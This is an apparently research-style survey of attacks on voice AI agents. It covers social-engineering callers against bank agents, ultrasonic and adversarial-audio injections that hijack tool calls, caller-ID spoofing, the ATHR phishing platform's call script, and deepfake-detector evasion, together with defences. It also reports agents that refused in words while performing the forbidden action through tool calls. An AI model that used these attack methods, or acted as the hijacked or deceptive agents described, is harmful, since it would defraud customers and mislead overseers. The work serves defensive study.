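The bank agent's instructions and tool descriptions show which decisions depend on the model. A transfer works like this:

1. The caller asks to move money. The agent asks for a phone number and the answer to a security question, such as the customer's city of birth.
2. The agent passes both to the authentication function. If they are correct, the function returns a session token, a temporary code for that customer's session.
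3. The agent calls the transfer function with the token, the two accounts and the amount.
4. The backend, the bank's own software behind the agent, checks the token and moves the money.

If a caller poses as a branch manager and gets the model to skip the security check, the model still has no token, because only the authentication function can issue one. If the model makes one up, the backend will reject the transfer. This protection depends on the backend checking the token, and Li and colleagues do not publish the backend's code.

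| Rule | What enforces it in the bank example |
|---|---|
| The caller's details must match the record | The authentication function |
| No transfer without a token | The backend, if it checks the token |
| The money must come from the caller's own account | Not specified; the backend would have to check |
| The call must end after two failed identity checks | The model, following its instructions |
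| A credit limit must not rise too far | Not specified; the function may approve requests automatically in a test mode |

The rule about failed checks would be simple to enforce in the backend, which could refuse a third attempt whatever the model did. Currently, the authentication function counts the failures, but the model has to read the count and end the call. If the model misses this step and the backend does not lock the account, the caller can keep guessing.

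The privilege escalation results are hard to interpret because the paper does not report whether the test mode for credit limits was switched on. If it was, some of the successful attacks may have been requests that the model passed on and the test software approved without checking them. At a real bank, the model would normally only submit the application, and other software would apply the lending rules.

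The judge counted an authentication bypass only if the agent acted without a valid session, so it would not have counted a thief who received a genuine token by giving the customer's city of birth. The 0% result therefore means that callers did not get around the check, but it does not show how many could have passed it with stolen details. A bank that identified customers by voice or telephone number instead would have to deal with cloned voices and forged numbers.

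The 0% for privacy leakage is similarly limited because the judge looked for personal details such as an email address, home address or date of birth. None of the bank agent's functions returns these, so an agent restricted to those functions could hardly leak them. The functions do return balances and transactions to anyone with a token.

### Problems with the Aegis figures

Fifty attempts can only produce rates that are multiples of 2%, but Li and colleagues report 10.4% for authentication bypass on GPT-4o. Ten repetitions of the 50 attempts would fit 69 of the 70 rates in the two main sets of results, but they mention no repetitions and do not explain how they averaged the results. They also do not give separate figures for the bank, the help desk and the dispatcher, so a reader can't tell whether one was easier to attack than the others.

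Li and colleagues write that authentication bypass succeeded in up to 20.8% of attempts with direct access, but the highest rate in their main results is 18.0%. The 20.8% appears in a supplementary test in which another model, Grok-4.1, played the attacker.

Three people who tried the attacks on agents with direct access to records bypassed authentication more often than the synthetic caller did. They succeeded in 13.6% to 22.0% of attempts, and their rate was three to five percentage points higher for each of the seven models. Their results for the other goals were mixed. The group was small and the paper does not give their number of calls, but the results with the synthetic caller may well understate what a practised con artist could achieve. The researchers did not try human callers against agents with query-only access.

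Personas made little difference, which Li and colleagues attribute to the strict policies they gave the agents. A female voice did better than a male one in 31 of 35 comparisons, but never by more than two percentage points.

The simulated attacker also had an unrealistic advantage. Its instructions list the bank's internal functions and tell it to issue tool calls, which a real caller cannot do. The paper does not explain how the test system handled those calls.

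A judge that reads only the transcript can also miss what the agent did. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of text agents, found that all six models it tested sometimes refused a request in words while carrying out the forbidden action through tool calls. When instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of its 266 refusals, though some of those calls may have been exploratory and made before the refusal. Conversely, the judge can count a transfer that the agent announced but never made.

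### Tests of newer speech models

Negi and colleagues reviewed 91 evaluations of voice agents published up to October 2026 and found that only 13 examined the agent's actions or their effect on outside systems.

Meyer and colleagues did both in July 2026. They work for Veris AI, which runs the simulation platform they used. Their agent, Riley, handles credit cards for a fictional bank and can freeze, cancel, replace or activate a card in a working database. They ran it on eleven voice systems, including OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and made 3,300 simulated calls. A language model judged each call from the conversation and the record of tool calls, but the researchers did not compare its judgments with human ones. In 32 of the 100 scenarios, the caller pressured the agent to break a rule.

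Direct attempts to get past the identity check nearly always failed. The agents correctly handled all 33 calls from someone posing as a branch manager and 32 of the 33 in which the caller spoke a prompt injection; the other injection call received no verdict. They correctly handled only 29 of 33 calls in which the caller claimed to have already passed the check.

The agents were much worse at keeping the details of the identity check secret. Callers had to give the last four digits of a card, a name, and an address or phone number. If something did not match, the agent was supposed to reveal nothing. The agents handled 13 of 33 calls correctly when callers tried to find out which detail was wrong, and 11 of 33 when callers tried to get the name or address on file.

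Such hints are valuable to a thief. Suppose a thief with a stolen card has ten possible names and ten possible addresses for its owner. If the agent says only that the details do not match, the thief may have to try all 100 combinations. If it says whether the name or the address is wrong, the thief can find the name first and then the address in at most 20 attempts.

Riley could look up the record to check the caller's answers, so the model knew which one was wrong. A verification function that returned only "match" or "no match" would keep that information from the model, much like the query-only access in *Aegis*. Meyer and colleagues did not test this change, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of direct and query-only access with 2026 speech models.

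Pressure also led agents to skip required steps. Riley had to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, the agents followed the rule in only 1 of 33 calls. A replacement function could enforce this order by rejecting requests for cards that are still active.

Newer audio language models did not always do better. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live handled 84.4% of the adversarial calls correctly and gpt-realtime-2 handled 69.8%, while one cascade with the older gpt-4.1-mini handled 81.2%. These scores cover the whole task, so a failed call was not always a security breach.

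Other tests also found that models are better at refusing harmful requests than at protecting private information. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that models refuse almost as reliably in speech as in text, but that in its harder privacy tests, even the strongest model leaked far more in audio than in text. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) gives a single illustrative example of an attack on a text-based telecoms agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent gave a customer's email address, phone number and postal address to an attacker who posed as a billing specialist and claimed that someone else had already authorised the request.

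### Attacks on services in use

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a caller talking a deployed telephone agent into a security breach. Companies may not notice these calls or may not disclose them, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such calls do not happen.

The security company Codewall says its AI agent tested Jack, a voice agent for job seekers that the public uses over the web, not by telephone. According to The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump*, the agent tried social engineering and jailbreaks in a 28-round conversation, but Jack's safeguards held. Jack did address it as "Mr. President" when it claimed to be Donald Trump. Codewall's agent had already taken over company accounts on the platform through four ordinary software flaws, without having to persuade Jack. The whole account comes from Codewall,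 and no one has verified it independently.

Criminals can still succeed by phoning people. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a breach at the Dutch telecoms company Odido. A hacker called a human customer support worker, captured the worker's login details with a fake web page and stole the personal data of more than six million people.

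The closest known case with an AI support agent involved text chat with Meta's assistant for recovering locked Instagram accounts. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that attackers asked the assistant to link someone else's account to an email address they controlled, and it then sent a password reset link to that address. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected accounts from the takeover.

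The attacks began around 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered them on 31 May. Meta put the number of affected accounts at 20,225. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta considers this an upper limit, because some of the requests may have come from the real owners.

Meta said the AI tool had worked as intended and blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. If that is right, the missing check would have stopped all the attackers, whereas a model better at spotting suspicious requests might have stopped some of them. Meta switched the assistant off and said it would fix the check before restoring the assistant.

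## Attacks carried by the sound itself

The simulated callers in *Aegis* attacked voice agents with words. An attacker can also change how those words sound, delivering the same sentence in another accent, at double speed, through an echo or underneath someone else's voice. A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of speech, and software can slightly adjust every one. Researchers call the result adversarial audio. A person may notice only music or an echoing room, while a model responds as if it had received an instruction.

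The attacker may be the person speaking to the agent, or a third party who plays a sound near the microphone or tampers with a recording that the user gives the agent.

### Commands on ultrasound

People can't hear sounds above about 20,000 Hz (cycles per second). Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used such sounds to send spoken commands to voice assistants. They took a steady ultrasonic tone and made its strength rise and fall with the recorded command. If *x*(t) is the command, *f* the frequency of the tone and *m* the depth of the variation, the loudspeaker plays:

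s(t) = (1 + m·x(t)) · cos(2πft)

A perfect microphone would pass on only ultrasound, which a filter behind it would remove. Real microphones and amplifiers distort the signal slightly, adding a small amount of the signal's square. Without its ultrasonic parts, this square is ½ + m·x(t) + ½m²·x(t)². The middle term is the original command at its normal pitch, so the filter lets it through.

The attack worked on Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Alexa, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) gives its longest range as about 175 cm. In Song and Mittal's parallel study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), the commands worked on an Android phone at three metres in every attempt and on an Amazon Echo at two metres in 80% of attempts. Other researchers later extended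 the range to 7.6 metres with an array of loudspeakers. The weakness is in the microphone, so replacing the software with a newer model does not remove it.

### How AudioJailbreak builds its sounds

*AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) considers two attackers. One is the user, who controls the whole recording and wants the model to produce forbidden text. The other can only play a sound after a genuine user has finished speaking, and does not know in advance what that user will say. The paper calls both attacks jailbreaks, but the second is closer to an indirect injection because the user is the victim.

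To attack someone else's conversation, the researchers prepared a sound in advance:

1. They chose a carrier, such as a spoken order, a harmless question, rain or music, and the words they wanted the model to answer with.
2. They joined the carrier to the end of a recorded question and fed both to a copy of the model.
3. They calculated how to change each number in the carrier to make the chosen answer more likely, and changed it slightly.
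4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times.

The attack searches for the alteration δ that minimises L(M(u ‖ c + δ), y), where *u* is the user's question, *c* is the carrier, ‖ joins the two recordings, M is the model, *y* is the chosen answer, and L measures how far the model is from giving that answer.

Step 3 requires the model's internal parameters, which are public for many models. A sound tuned to one question almost never worked on others, so the researchers tuned each sound on several questions at once. They also simulated the echoes of different rooms and varied the delay between the question and the sound. The calculation took 154 seconds on average.

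The third party tried to make the model answer with a fixed, rude refusal. This worked in nearly every attempt on most of the eight models when the team supplied the audio as a file. The attacking user had the harder goal of making the model produce detailed harmful content. On every model, that attack worked at least once in ten tries for 46% or more of the requests.

The team also tested the third-party attack in a room with an air conditioner, a ticking clock, and noise from traffic and conversation outside. One loudspeaker played the user's question, another played the prepared sound, and an iPhone recorded both. The ranges below cover the eight models.

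| Distance from the phone | Tries that succeeded | Questions with at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66% to 84% | 94% to 100% |
| 2 metres | 40% to 68% | 40% to 92% |
| 3 metres | 22% to 44% | 30% to 70% |

Without the simulated echoes, the attack never worked through the air on the one model used for this comparison, even though the researchers set no limit on how much they could alter the carrier.

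In a listening test, 30 people judged whether the altered music and sound effects contained an instruction, and 90% of their judgements were "no". Users can still hear the audio, however, so they might wonder why music starts after every question.

Sounds tuned on other models also had some effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, whose parameters are secret. The attacking user never succeeded, but the third party succeeded at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of questions, depending on the model used for tuning. However, the carrier in this test was an audible order to ignore the previous instruction, so the words may have contributed as much as the altered waveform. In all these tests, the attacker controlled only what the model said, since the models had no tools.

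### Accents, languages and disguised noise

*AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) describes an earlier attack in which the speaker was always the attacker. It added a tuned sound after a harmful request and used a sound classifier to make that sound resemble everyday noise. Chen, Song and colleagues point out that anyone nearby could still hear the request. They did not compare success rates with AdvWave because its code was not public.

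A speaker can also attack a model without access to its parameters. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) tested harmful requests in several languages and accents, with effects such as echo and whispering. The largest increase in success rate was 57.25 percentage points, for Kenyan-accented speech with added reverberation on a model called MERaLiON, but this was not typical. Multilingual attacks in audio alone succeeded 3.1 times as often as attacks in text alone.

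Speech does not always help the attacker, though. Chen, Song and colleagues converted well-known text jailbreaks into speech, and the spoken versions succeeded against audio language models only 9.1% of the time, compared with 42.7% in text. One reason was that some models accept no more than 30 seconds of audio, and the scripts ran longer.

Given these results, it is risky to rely on a model's refusals in a call centre with international customers. A bank can't treat a foreign accent or a bad echo as a sign of an attack, because many honest callers have one or both.

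### Hidden audio that triggers tool calls

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a third party's audio could make a model act. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed that an attacker alters a recording, which the user then gives to an assistant to transcribe or discuss. The recording could be a song, an online video or one participant's voice in a meeting. The attacker has a copy of the model but does not know what the user will ask.

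AudioHijack broadly resembles AudioJailbreak but shapes the alterations to sound like the natural reverberation of a room. It also steers the model's attention (the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the input affects the output) towards the altered recording and away from the user's request. The attack aimed to make the model output either a tool call or an instruction in ordinary words that the model then acted on.

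Three of the 13 attacked models could use tools. The researchers tuned each recording on 100 user requests and tested it on 100 others. The table shows how often the model made the intended tool call correctly. Where there are two figures, they are for the two forms of target output.

| Action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a web search chosen by the attacker | 99%, 100% | 92%, 91% | 96%, 91% |
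| Download the attacker's file | 100%, 86% | 83%, 78% | 95%, 89% |
| Read the calendar, then email it out | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Voxtral-Mini did better on the last task because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The researchers then sent altered recordings to three commercial agents. The recordings caused tool misuse in 58% of trials on Microsoft's agent, and in 65% and 41% on two agents from Mistral AI, a French developer. The researchers had picked recordings that already worked on their own copies of related models, so an untested recording would probably succeed less often. They also sent the audio as files instead of playing it through a loudspeaker, so the results apply better to an assistant that processes uploads than to one listening in a room.

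An attack can work by altering only part of a recording. In a test where the only goal was to stop a small model from responding to audio, altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip succeeded 58% of the time, and altering 30 seconds succeeded 89%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (*Piggybacking on Perception*, 2026) studied an attacker who has no copy of the model and talks over the user. They mixed 200 pairs of harmless and malicious commands in ten ways, including simulated ultrasound, fast speech, foreign languages and whispering. They also made the malicious command louder and opened it with a phrase announcing a new task. They gave the mixtures to eleven models in a sandbox with more than 50 tools, and used another model to judge from the logs which command each had followed.

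On average, the models followed the malicious command in 49.4% of tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable at 69.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least at 27.0%. But Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of the user's commands even without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so its low rate may reflect a weaker ability to follow any spoken command. Success rates varied even more by attack method than by model. Foreign-language commands succeeded in 72.4% of tests and whispered ones in 5.8%.

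The team tried some of the attacks on the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone whose assistant can operate apps. While the user asked about the weather and a travel route, an ultrasonic command made the phone share its live location and text the link to the attacker. In trials with 20 volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. With dialect commands, volunteers often heard a voice but did not understand the command.

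The loudspeaker's position also affected success. At half a metre, average success fell from 69% with the loudspeaker facing the device to 28% at a right angle. At two to five metres, foreign-language commands still worked in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance, though these were individual demonstrations, not measured rates.

### What survives a telephone call

A traditional telephone line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. Digital telephone networks usually measure the sound 8,000 times a second, a rate too low to represent any frequency above 4,000 Hz. If a caller plays ultrasound into the phone, the ultrasound itself will not reach the agent.

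An attacker standing near a genuine customer might still succeed, because the microphone in the customer's phone could turn the ultrasound into ordinary speech, which the line would then carry. This is an inference from how DolphinAttack works, not a test result, and the phone's noise suppression might interfere.

The line is meant for speech, so it carries spoken instructions, accents, foreign languages and background voices. Small changes an attacker makes to the waveform are less certain to survive, because a codec, the software that compresses sound for transmission, discards details that listeners will hardly miss and may discard those changes too.

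Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, designed an attack to survive compression. They altered the audio in one codec's compressed representation, then tuned the changes while repeatedly compressing the result with Opus, a codec common in internet calls. In one scenario, they altered 50 recordings of routine banking requests to make a model disclose a PIN, confirm a transfer or give a similar forbidden response. The table shows how often the model produced the exact words they wanted.

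| Opus bitrate | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kbit/s | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| 32 kbit/s | 62% | 50% | 14% |
| 64 kbit/s | 76% | 80% | 40% |
| 128 kbit/s | 82% | 88% | 48% |

A conventional attack on the waveform, tuned in the same way, never exceeded a 26% success rate on Qwen2-Audio. The paper's claim that no earlier attack had survived compression is too strong, because AudioJailbreak's third-party attack succeeded more than 90% of the time after MP3 or AAC compression. However, that attack needed only one fixed phrase, and some of its carriers worked without alteration.

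Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues mention G.711, the standard codec of digital telephone lines, but they tested Opus, MP3 and AAC instead. Their result at 64 kbit/s doesn't show how the attack would perform over G.711, which uses the same bitrate but carries a narrower range of frequencies. About 88% of the energy in their alterations was below 4,000 Hz, which would help on a telephone line. However, a third or more was below 400 Hz, and the line removes much of the sound at the bottom of that range. An attacker could tune the alterations for a telephone line, but these results don't show how well that would work.

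*Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) reports that altered recordings sent over a real telephone network still fooled software that detects fake voices, so the network does not necessarily destroy adversarial audio. But that software only decides whether a voice is genuine, and changing that decision is easier than making a language model produce a particular tool call.

A caller also needs to know which model the company uses. Alterations that Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues tuned for one of their three models did not work on the other two. But a caller has less need to disguise the sound if no person at the company is listening. Even a successful attack would not give the caller a valid session token in a system like the *Aegis* bank. Audio played near a genuine customer could be more dangerous because it might arrive after the customer has passed the identity check.

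### How well the defences work

If a voice agent transcribes speech before passing it to its language model, alterations to the sound aimed at an audio language model may disappear, but spoken instructions remain. In Chen, Song and colleagues' tests on a system of this kind, jailbreaks in ordinary sentences still worked when spoken. A method that relies on strings of nonsense failed because the strings did not survive the conversion to speech and back. Transcription does not stop ultrasonic commands either, because the microphone has already turned them into speech. It may also add a background voice to the transcript as if the caller had spoken.

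Filters for offensive content are poorly suited to detecting these attacks. Meta's Llama-Guard-3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught none of AudioJailbreak's third-party attacks, whose only suspicious feature in text was one swear word. A request to email a calendar would contain no offensive words for a filter to detect.

Other filters examine the audio or the model's response to it. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried distorting a recording and checking how much the model's output changed, but this barely distinguished altered recordings from normal ones. Asking the model to review its own response caught 28% of attacks. A detector based on the model's attention caught 93%, and 98% of its alarms were correct. To evade this detector, the researchers made their attack steer the model's attention less strongly. The detector then caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's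 success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

A developer can also warn the model. One prompt in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) tells it to ignore overlapping speech and answer whichever instruction seems most coherent and relevant. The model must still identify the user, and an attacker can speak clearly too. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that a warning with examples lowered AudioHijack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most goals.

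Training on altered audio might help, but Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues only suggest it for future work. Such training may have limits, since GPT-4o-Audio refused every request for harmful content, which developers train models to refuse, but sometimes obeyed a strange order after a harmless question.

Speaker separation works better against overlapping voices. A system by Liu, Li and colleagues splits the sound into two tracks, checks whether they come from different speakers, and blocks the input if the quieter track contains meaningful words. It cut the success rate of simulated ultrasonic commands from 81.6% to 34.0%, and of foreign-language commands from 72.4% to 29.0%. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless commands amid traffic, on a bus, in a park or at a station, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room.

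The system does not need a stored sample of the user's voice, but the researchers warn that it is less reliable if an attacker replays or clones that voice. It also has nothing to separate when the attacker is the caller and speaks alone.

Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a command when the system is unsure. Voxtral-Mini's questions before sending email had a similar benefit. But if the agent accepts a spoken "yes", the attacker's audio could supply that too. A button on the phone's screen would be safer, as long as the agent cannot press it.

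## Forged callers and automated fraud on the telephone line

A voice agent can understand every word of a call and still be talking to an impostor. An impostor may be able to supply all the usual evidence of a caller's identity: the number on the display, the answers to security questions, the sound of the voice, and a code read aloud.

### What a displayed number proves

When someone makes a call, their telephone company sends a number with it, and the receiving phone displays that number. The displayed number can differ from the one the call came from. Some providers let customers choose it so that, for example, a business can show its main number on calls from every desk. A thief can use the same feature to display a bank's number when calling a customer, or a customer's number when calling a bank.

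In the United States, telephone companies try to prevent this by signing calls under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, explains the process in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules:

1. The caller's provider creates a digital token containing the displayed number, the provider's name and a grade of A, B or C.
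2. The provider signs the token with a secret key.
3. The token travels with the call to the recipient's provider.
4. The recipient's provider checks the signature with a matching public key. It can then use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

An A means the provider knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means the provider knows the customer but has not verified that right. A C means the provider has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad.

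Even a correct A-level attestation does not identify the person speaking, who could be a relative of the customer or a thief with a stolen phone. A fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can also get an A-level attestation for it. Signing works only on networks that use internet technology. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) proposed that providers with older networks adopt other ways to authenticate numbers.

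A more serious problem is that providers grade their own customers' calls. The provider Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that used forged numbers and played a fake recording of President Biden's voice, because it relied on its customer's word that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls made with forged numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. Both organisations have an interest in stricter rules, but the FCC also considers wrong grades a widespread problem.

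Some wrong grades come from dishonest providers, but honest providers also get grades wrong when they lack information. A customer may rent a number from one company and make calls through another, or buy the service from a reseller, so the company signing the call has never dealt with the caller. A bank's voice agent could reasonably ask for more evidence when a call is graded C, but it should not accept an A as proof of identity.

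### Security questions and codes read aloud

Security questions usually ask for facts that rarely change, such as a date of birth, so a thief who learns the answer can use it on every later call. A breach like the one at the telecoms company Odido therefore also affects any other company that asks callers for the same facts.

The bank texts a one-time code to the customer's phone and asks the caller to read it back. The code expires quickly, so an old leak does not reveal it. The bank assumes that a caller who knows the code is holding the phone, but a thief might be on another line with the customer, asking for the code.

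### How ATHR gets a code from its victim

ATHR is a criminal platform that automates this kind of deception. It costs $4,000 plus 10% of the profits, according to Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026), a report published in April by a company that sells email security. ATHR targets people. The AI voice agent works for the criminals, and the attack goes as follows:

1. The criminal sends an email that looks like a security alert. ATHR's mailer forges the sender's address, and its Google template has ten fields for details such as the victim's location and the time of a supposed login attempt. The email contains a telephone number, with no malicious link or attachment for a filter to detect.
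2. The victim calls the number. Software of the kind used in ordinary call centres connects them to a person or to the AI agent.
3. The AI agent follows a ten-part script. It describes suspicious activity on the account, asks about a phone number the victim will not recognise and begins a fake recovery process.
4. During the call, the victim enters an email address and password on a fake login page. ATHR has pages for eight brands, including Google, Microsoft and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The criminal can watch the victim's progress and switch them to another page to match the conversation.
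5. The agent asks the victim for a six-digit verification code.

The report does not describe how the criminals use the code. They probably enter the stolen password on the real website, which then sends the code to the victim as a second check. Call signing would not help the victim, because it verifies the caller's number and here the victim is the caller.

Abnormal AI's evidence that criminals were using ATHR consists of screenshots. One showed 243 interactions and 12 active sessions, and another showed captured email addresses and passwords with the times they were entered. The screenshots suggest a working system, but the data shown could be test data. Abnormal AI reports no identified victims or losses.

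It also does not report how many of the 243 interactions involved the AI agent. ATHR has a separate workspace for human callers, so people may have handled most of the calls. The claim that one criminal can run campaigns against several brands without trained callers therefore describes the product's features. There are no figures for how often the AI agent obtains a code.

The report also claims that ATHR's emails often pass the standard checks on a sender's address, but gives no test results. These checks are meant to catch forged addresses, so criminals can get past them by sending a lure through a company's genuine notification system, which Abnormal AI mentions as a particular problem.

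### If an AI agent answers the call

A criminal can try to deceive a bank's voice agent by calling the bank directly with personal details they already have, without needing an email or a fake login page.

The documented evidence comes from related settings. Attackers used text chat to persuade Meta's support assistant to send them password reset links. The synthetic callers in *Aegis* got around authentication only when the agent could read customer records directly. In *Cybersecurity Awareness Month*, Bariah describes a test of TelecomGPT, a language model for the telecoms industry, with 25 hostile text prompts. Claiming to be a developer got past its safeguards. Many of the other prompts were meant to make it repeat false technical claims, so the test is weak evidence of how well a bank's agent would protect an account.

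We can only infer how an ATHR-style attack would work on an AI agent. A company's agent usually runs on the same model and instructions for every call, so a story that works once may keep working until someone notices. An attacker with an automated caller could try many stories in parallel and refine the best one. Human staff can be deceived too, but the same story may not work on all of them, and one suspicious employee can warn the rest.

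An AI agent could also be the victim of the original ATHR attack. A personal assistant that can read its owner's email and make calls might find the fake security alert, call the number and read out a code from the owner's mailbox. This would be an indirect prompt injection that starts in an email and continues over the telephone.

### Cloned voices and the software that looks for them

Some companies use speaker verification, which identifies customers by their voices. The software converts a recording of the customer into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that describes how they sound. It then compares later callers' voices with the voiceprint and accepts those that are similar enough.

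A voice-cloning program takes a sample of someone's speech and generates new speech that sounds like them. A voiceprint check tests how similar a caller sounds to the person they claim to be, so a better clone is more likely to pass. A company that relies on voiceprints therefore also needs a deepfake detector, which tries to tell synthetic speech from real speech.

Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues (2026), in *FoeGlass*, tested how easily synthetic speech gets past such detectors. Some of the team work for Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. Their method has a language model direct a speech generator:

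1. The language model chooses a sentence and, where the generator allows it, settings such as voice, speed and style.
2. The generator produces a recording.
3. The detector scores how likely the recording is to be real.
4. The language model receives the score, along with a warning if the recording is too similar to earlier ones. It then uses the most successful and most recent attempts to choose the next sentence and settings.

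The researchers tried this on eight open-source detectors with three speech generators, making 500 recordings for each combination and repeating the process five times. The table shows how often four of the detectors mistook recordings from one generator, xTTS-v2, for real speech. The first three detectors are the same type of model but take different representations of the sound as input. All four were trained on the benchmark, ASVspoof5, a standard collection of real and fake speech, but its xTTS-v2 recordings were kept for testing.

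| Detector | Missed in the benchmark | Missed without feedback | Missed with FoeGlass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, constant-Q input | 0.005% | 53.8% | 93.8% |
| Vision transformer, mel-spectrogram input | 0.2% | 23.1% | 68.1% |
| Vision transformer, MFCC input | 2.1% | 88.9% | 94.0% |
| Audio spectrogram transformer | 6.7% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

The first detector missed almost no synthetic speech in the benchmark, but it missed more than half of the new recordings from the same generator, even when the language model had no feedback. A low error rate on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how a detector will perform on other synthetic speech. The last detector did well on these new recordings but missed more than 95% of those from another generator, Kokoro-82M, again without feedback.

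An impostor calling a bank would not normally see the score from the bank's detector, so they could not run FoeGlass against it directly, but they could tune recordings against a detector of their own. Dehdashtian and colleagues found that recordings tuned against one detector usually fooled others more often than untuned recordings did.

These rates may not apply to banks. The researchers did not test commercial detectors. Their language model could choose any sentence, while an impostor has to answer the bank's questions. The recordings only had to sound human, but an impostor's clone would also have to match a particular customer's voiceprint.

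The main tests also did not send the recordings through a telephone line. A line could hide signs of synthetic speech from a detector, but it might also damage a carefully tuned recording. The 2021 attacks over a real telephone network suggest that tuned recordings can still work after transmission, though those attacks targeted older detectors.

Retraining detectors on FoeGlass recordings can help. One detector, RawNetLite, missed 49.6% of new recordings from the same generator before retraining and 8.2% after. (The paper's table labels these figures accuracy, but the text makes sense only if they are error rates.) The new recordings were made without feedback, so the result does not show that the detector would withstand another round of FoeGlass. The main results also leave out false alarms, which matter to a bank because each one could lock out a genuine customer.

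### Bills, premium numbers and busy lines

An attacker can cost a company money without getting past its identity check. Telephone companies often charge by the minute, and a voice agent adds charges for the models that process the call. If the company has a freephone number, it also pays for incoming calls. The examples here follow from how telephone billing works, not from recorded attacks on AI agents.

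The average number of lines in use equals the rate of new calls multiplied by their average length. If an attacker's software starts ten calls a minute and keeps each one open for ten minutes, it occupies 100 lines. A company that has paid for 100 simultaneous calls then has no lines left for its customers. If each call costs the company 10 cents a minute, the attack would add $14,400 a day to its bill.

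An attacker can also profit from an agent that places calls by renting a premium-rate number, which earns the attacker part of what callers pay. The attacker can leave a message asking the company to call back, then keep its agent talking for as long as possible. The agent may not detect the fraud, because returning customers' calls is part of its job.

The harness can prevent much of this with a maximum call length, a daily spending limit and a list of countries and number types the agent may call. Limiting how often each number can call in is less effective, because an attacker can display a different number each time.

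### What the US rules require

On 8 February 2024, the FCC (2024) announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a law that restricts automated calls. According to JD Supra, the ruling applies the law's existing restrictions to these voices rather than banning them all, although the FCC's headline described AI voices in robocalls as illegal. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that telemarketers generally need written consent before calling someone with such a voice, even if a live person is controlling it.

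The ruling is a poor fit for ATHR. The law forbids "initiating" artificial-voice calls to homes without consent, according to the text quoted in a later proposal by the FCC (2024), but ATHR's victims place the calls themselves. A thief who calls a bank with a cloned voice does initiate the call, but the bank's line is not a home line. In both cases the criminals are already committing fraud, so a consent rule is unlikely to deter them. The ruling does give state attorneys general another way to pursue illegal robocallers they can identify.

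The 2024 proposal would also require callers to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of a call, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*. Impostors would not comply with this requirement, though honest companies would.

In 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political groups use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without consent (KSAT, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). On 20 October, the FCC said that it did not intend to propose such a change before the November elections (Cole, *FCC Making 'Zero' Plans To Ease Political Robocall Rules*, 2026).

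Rules for telephone companies may constrain attackers more, because criminals need someone to supply their numbers and carry their calls. Fox News' *FCC cracks down on robocall reporting violations* describes fines of $10,000 for providers that file false information about their measures against robocalls. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC also voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US numbers.

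The FCC proposed other changes in spring 2026. One would require providers to collect at least a name, physical address, government ID number and second telephone number from each customer, according to Mondaq's *FCC Proposes Stronger “Know Your Customer” Rules* (2026). Another would define what a provider must check before giving a call an A grade. These rules would make it harder to rent a number anonymously or get a good grade for a call from a forged number, but a criminal could still use a stolen identity or take over a genuine customer's phone.

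### Calling back and confirming through a second channel

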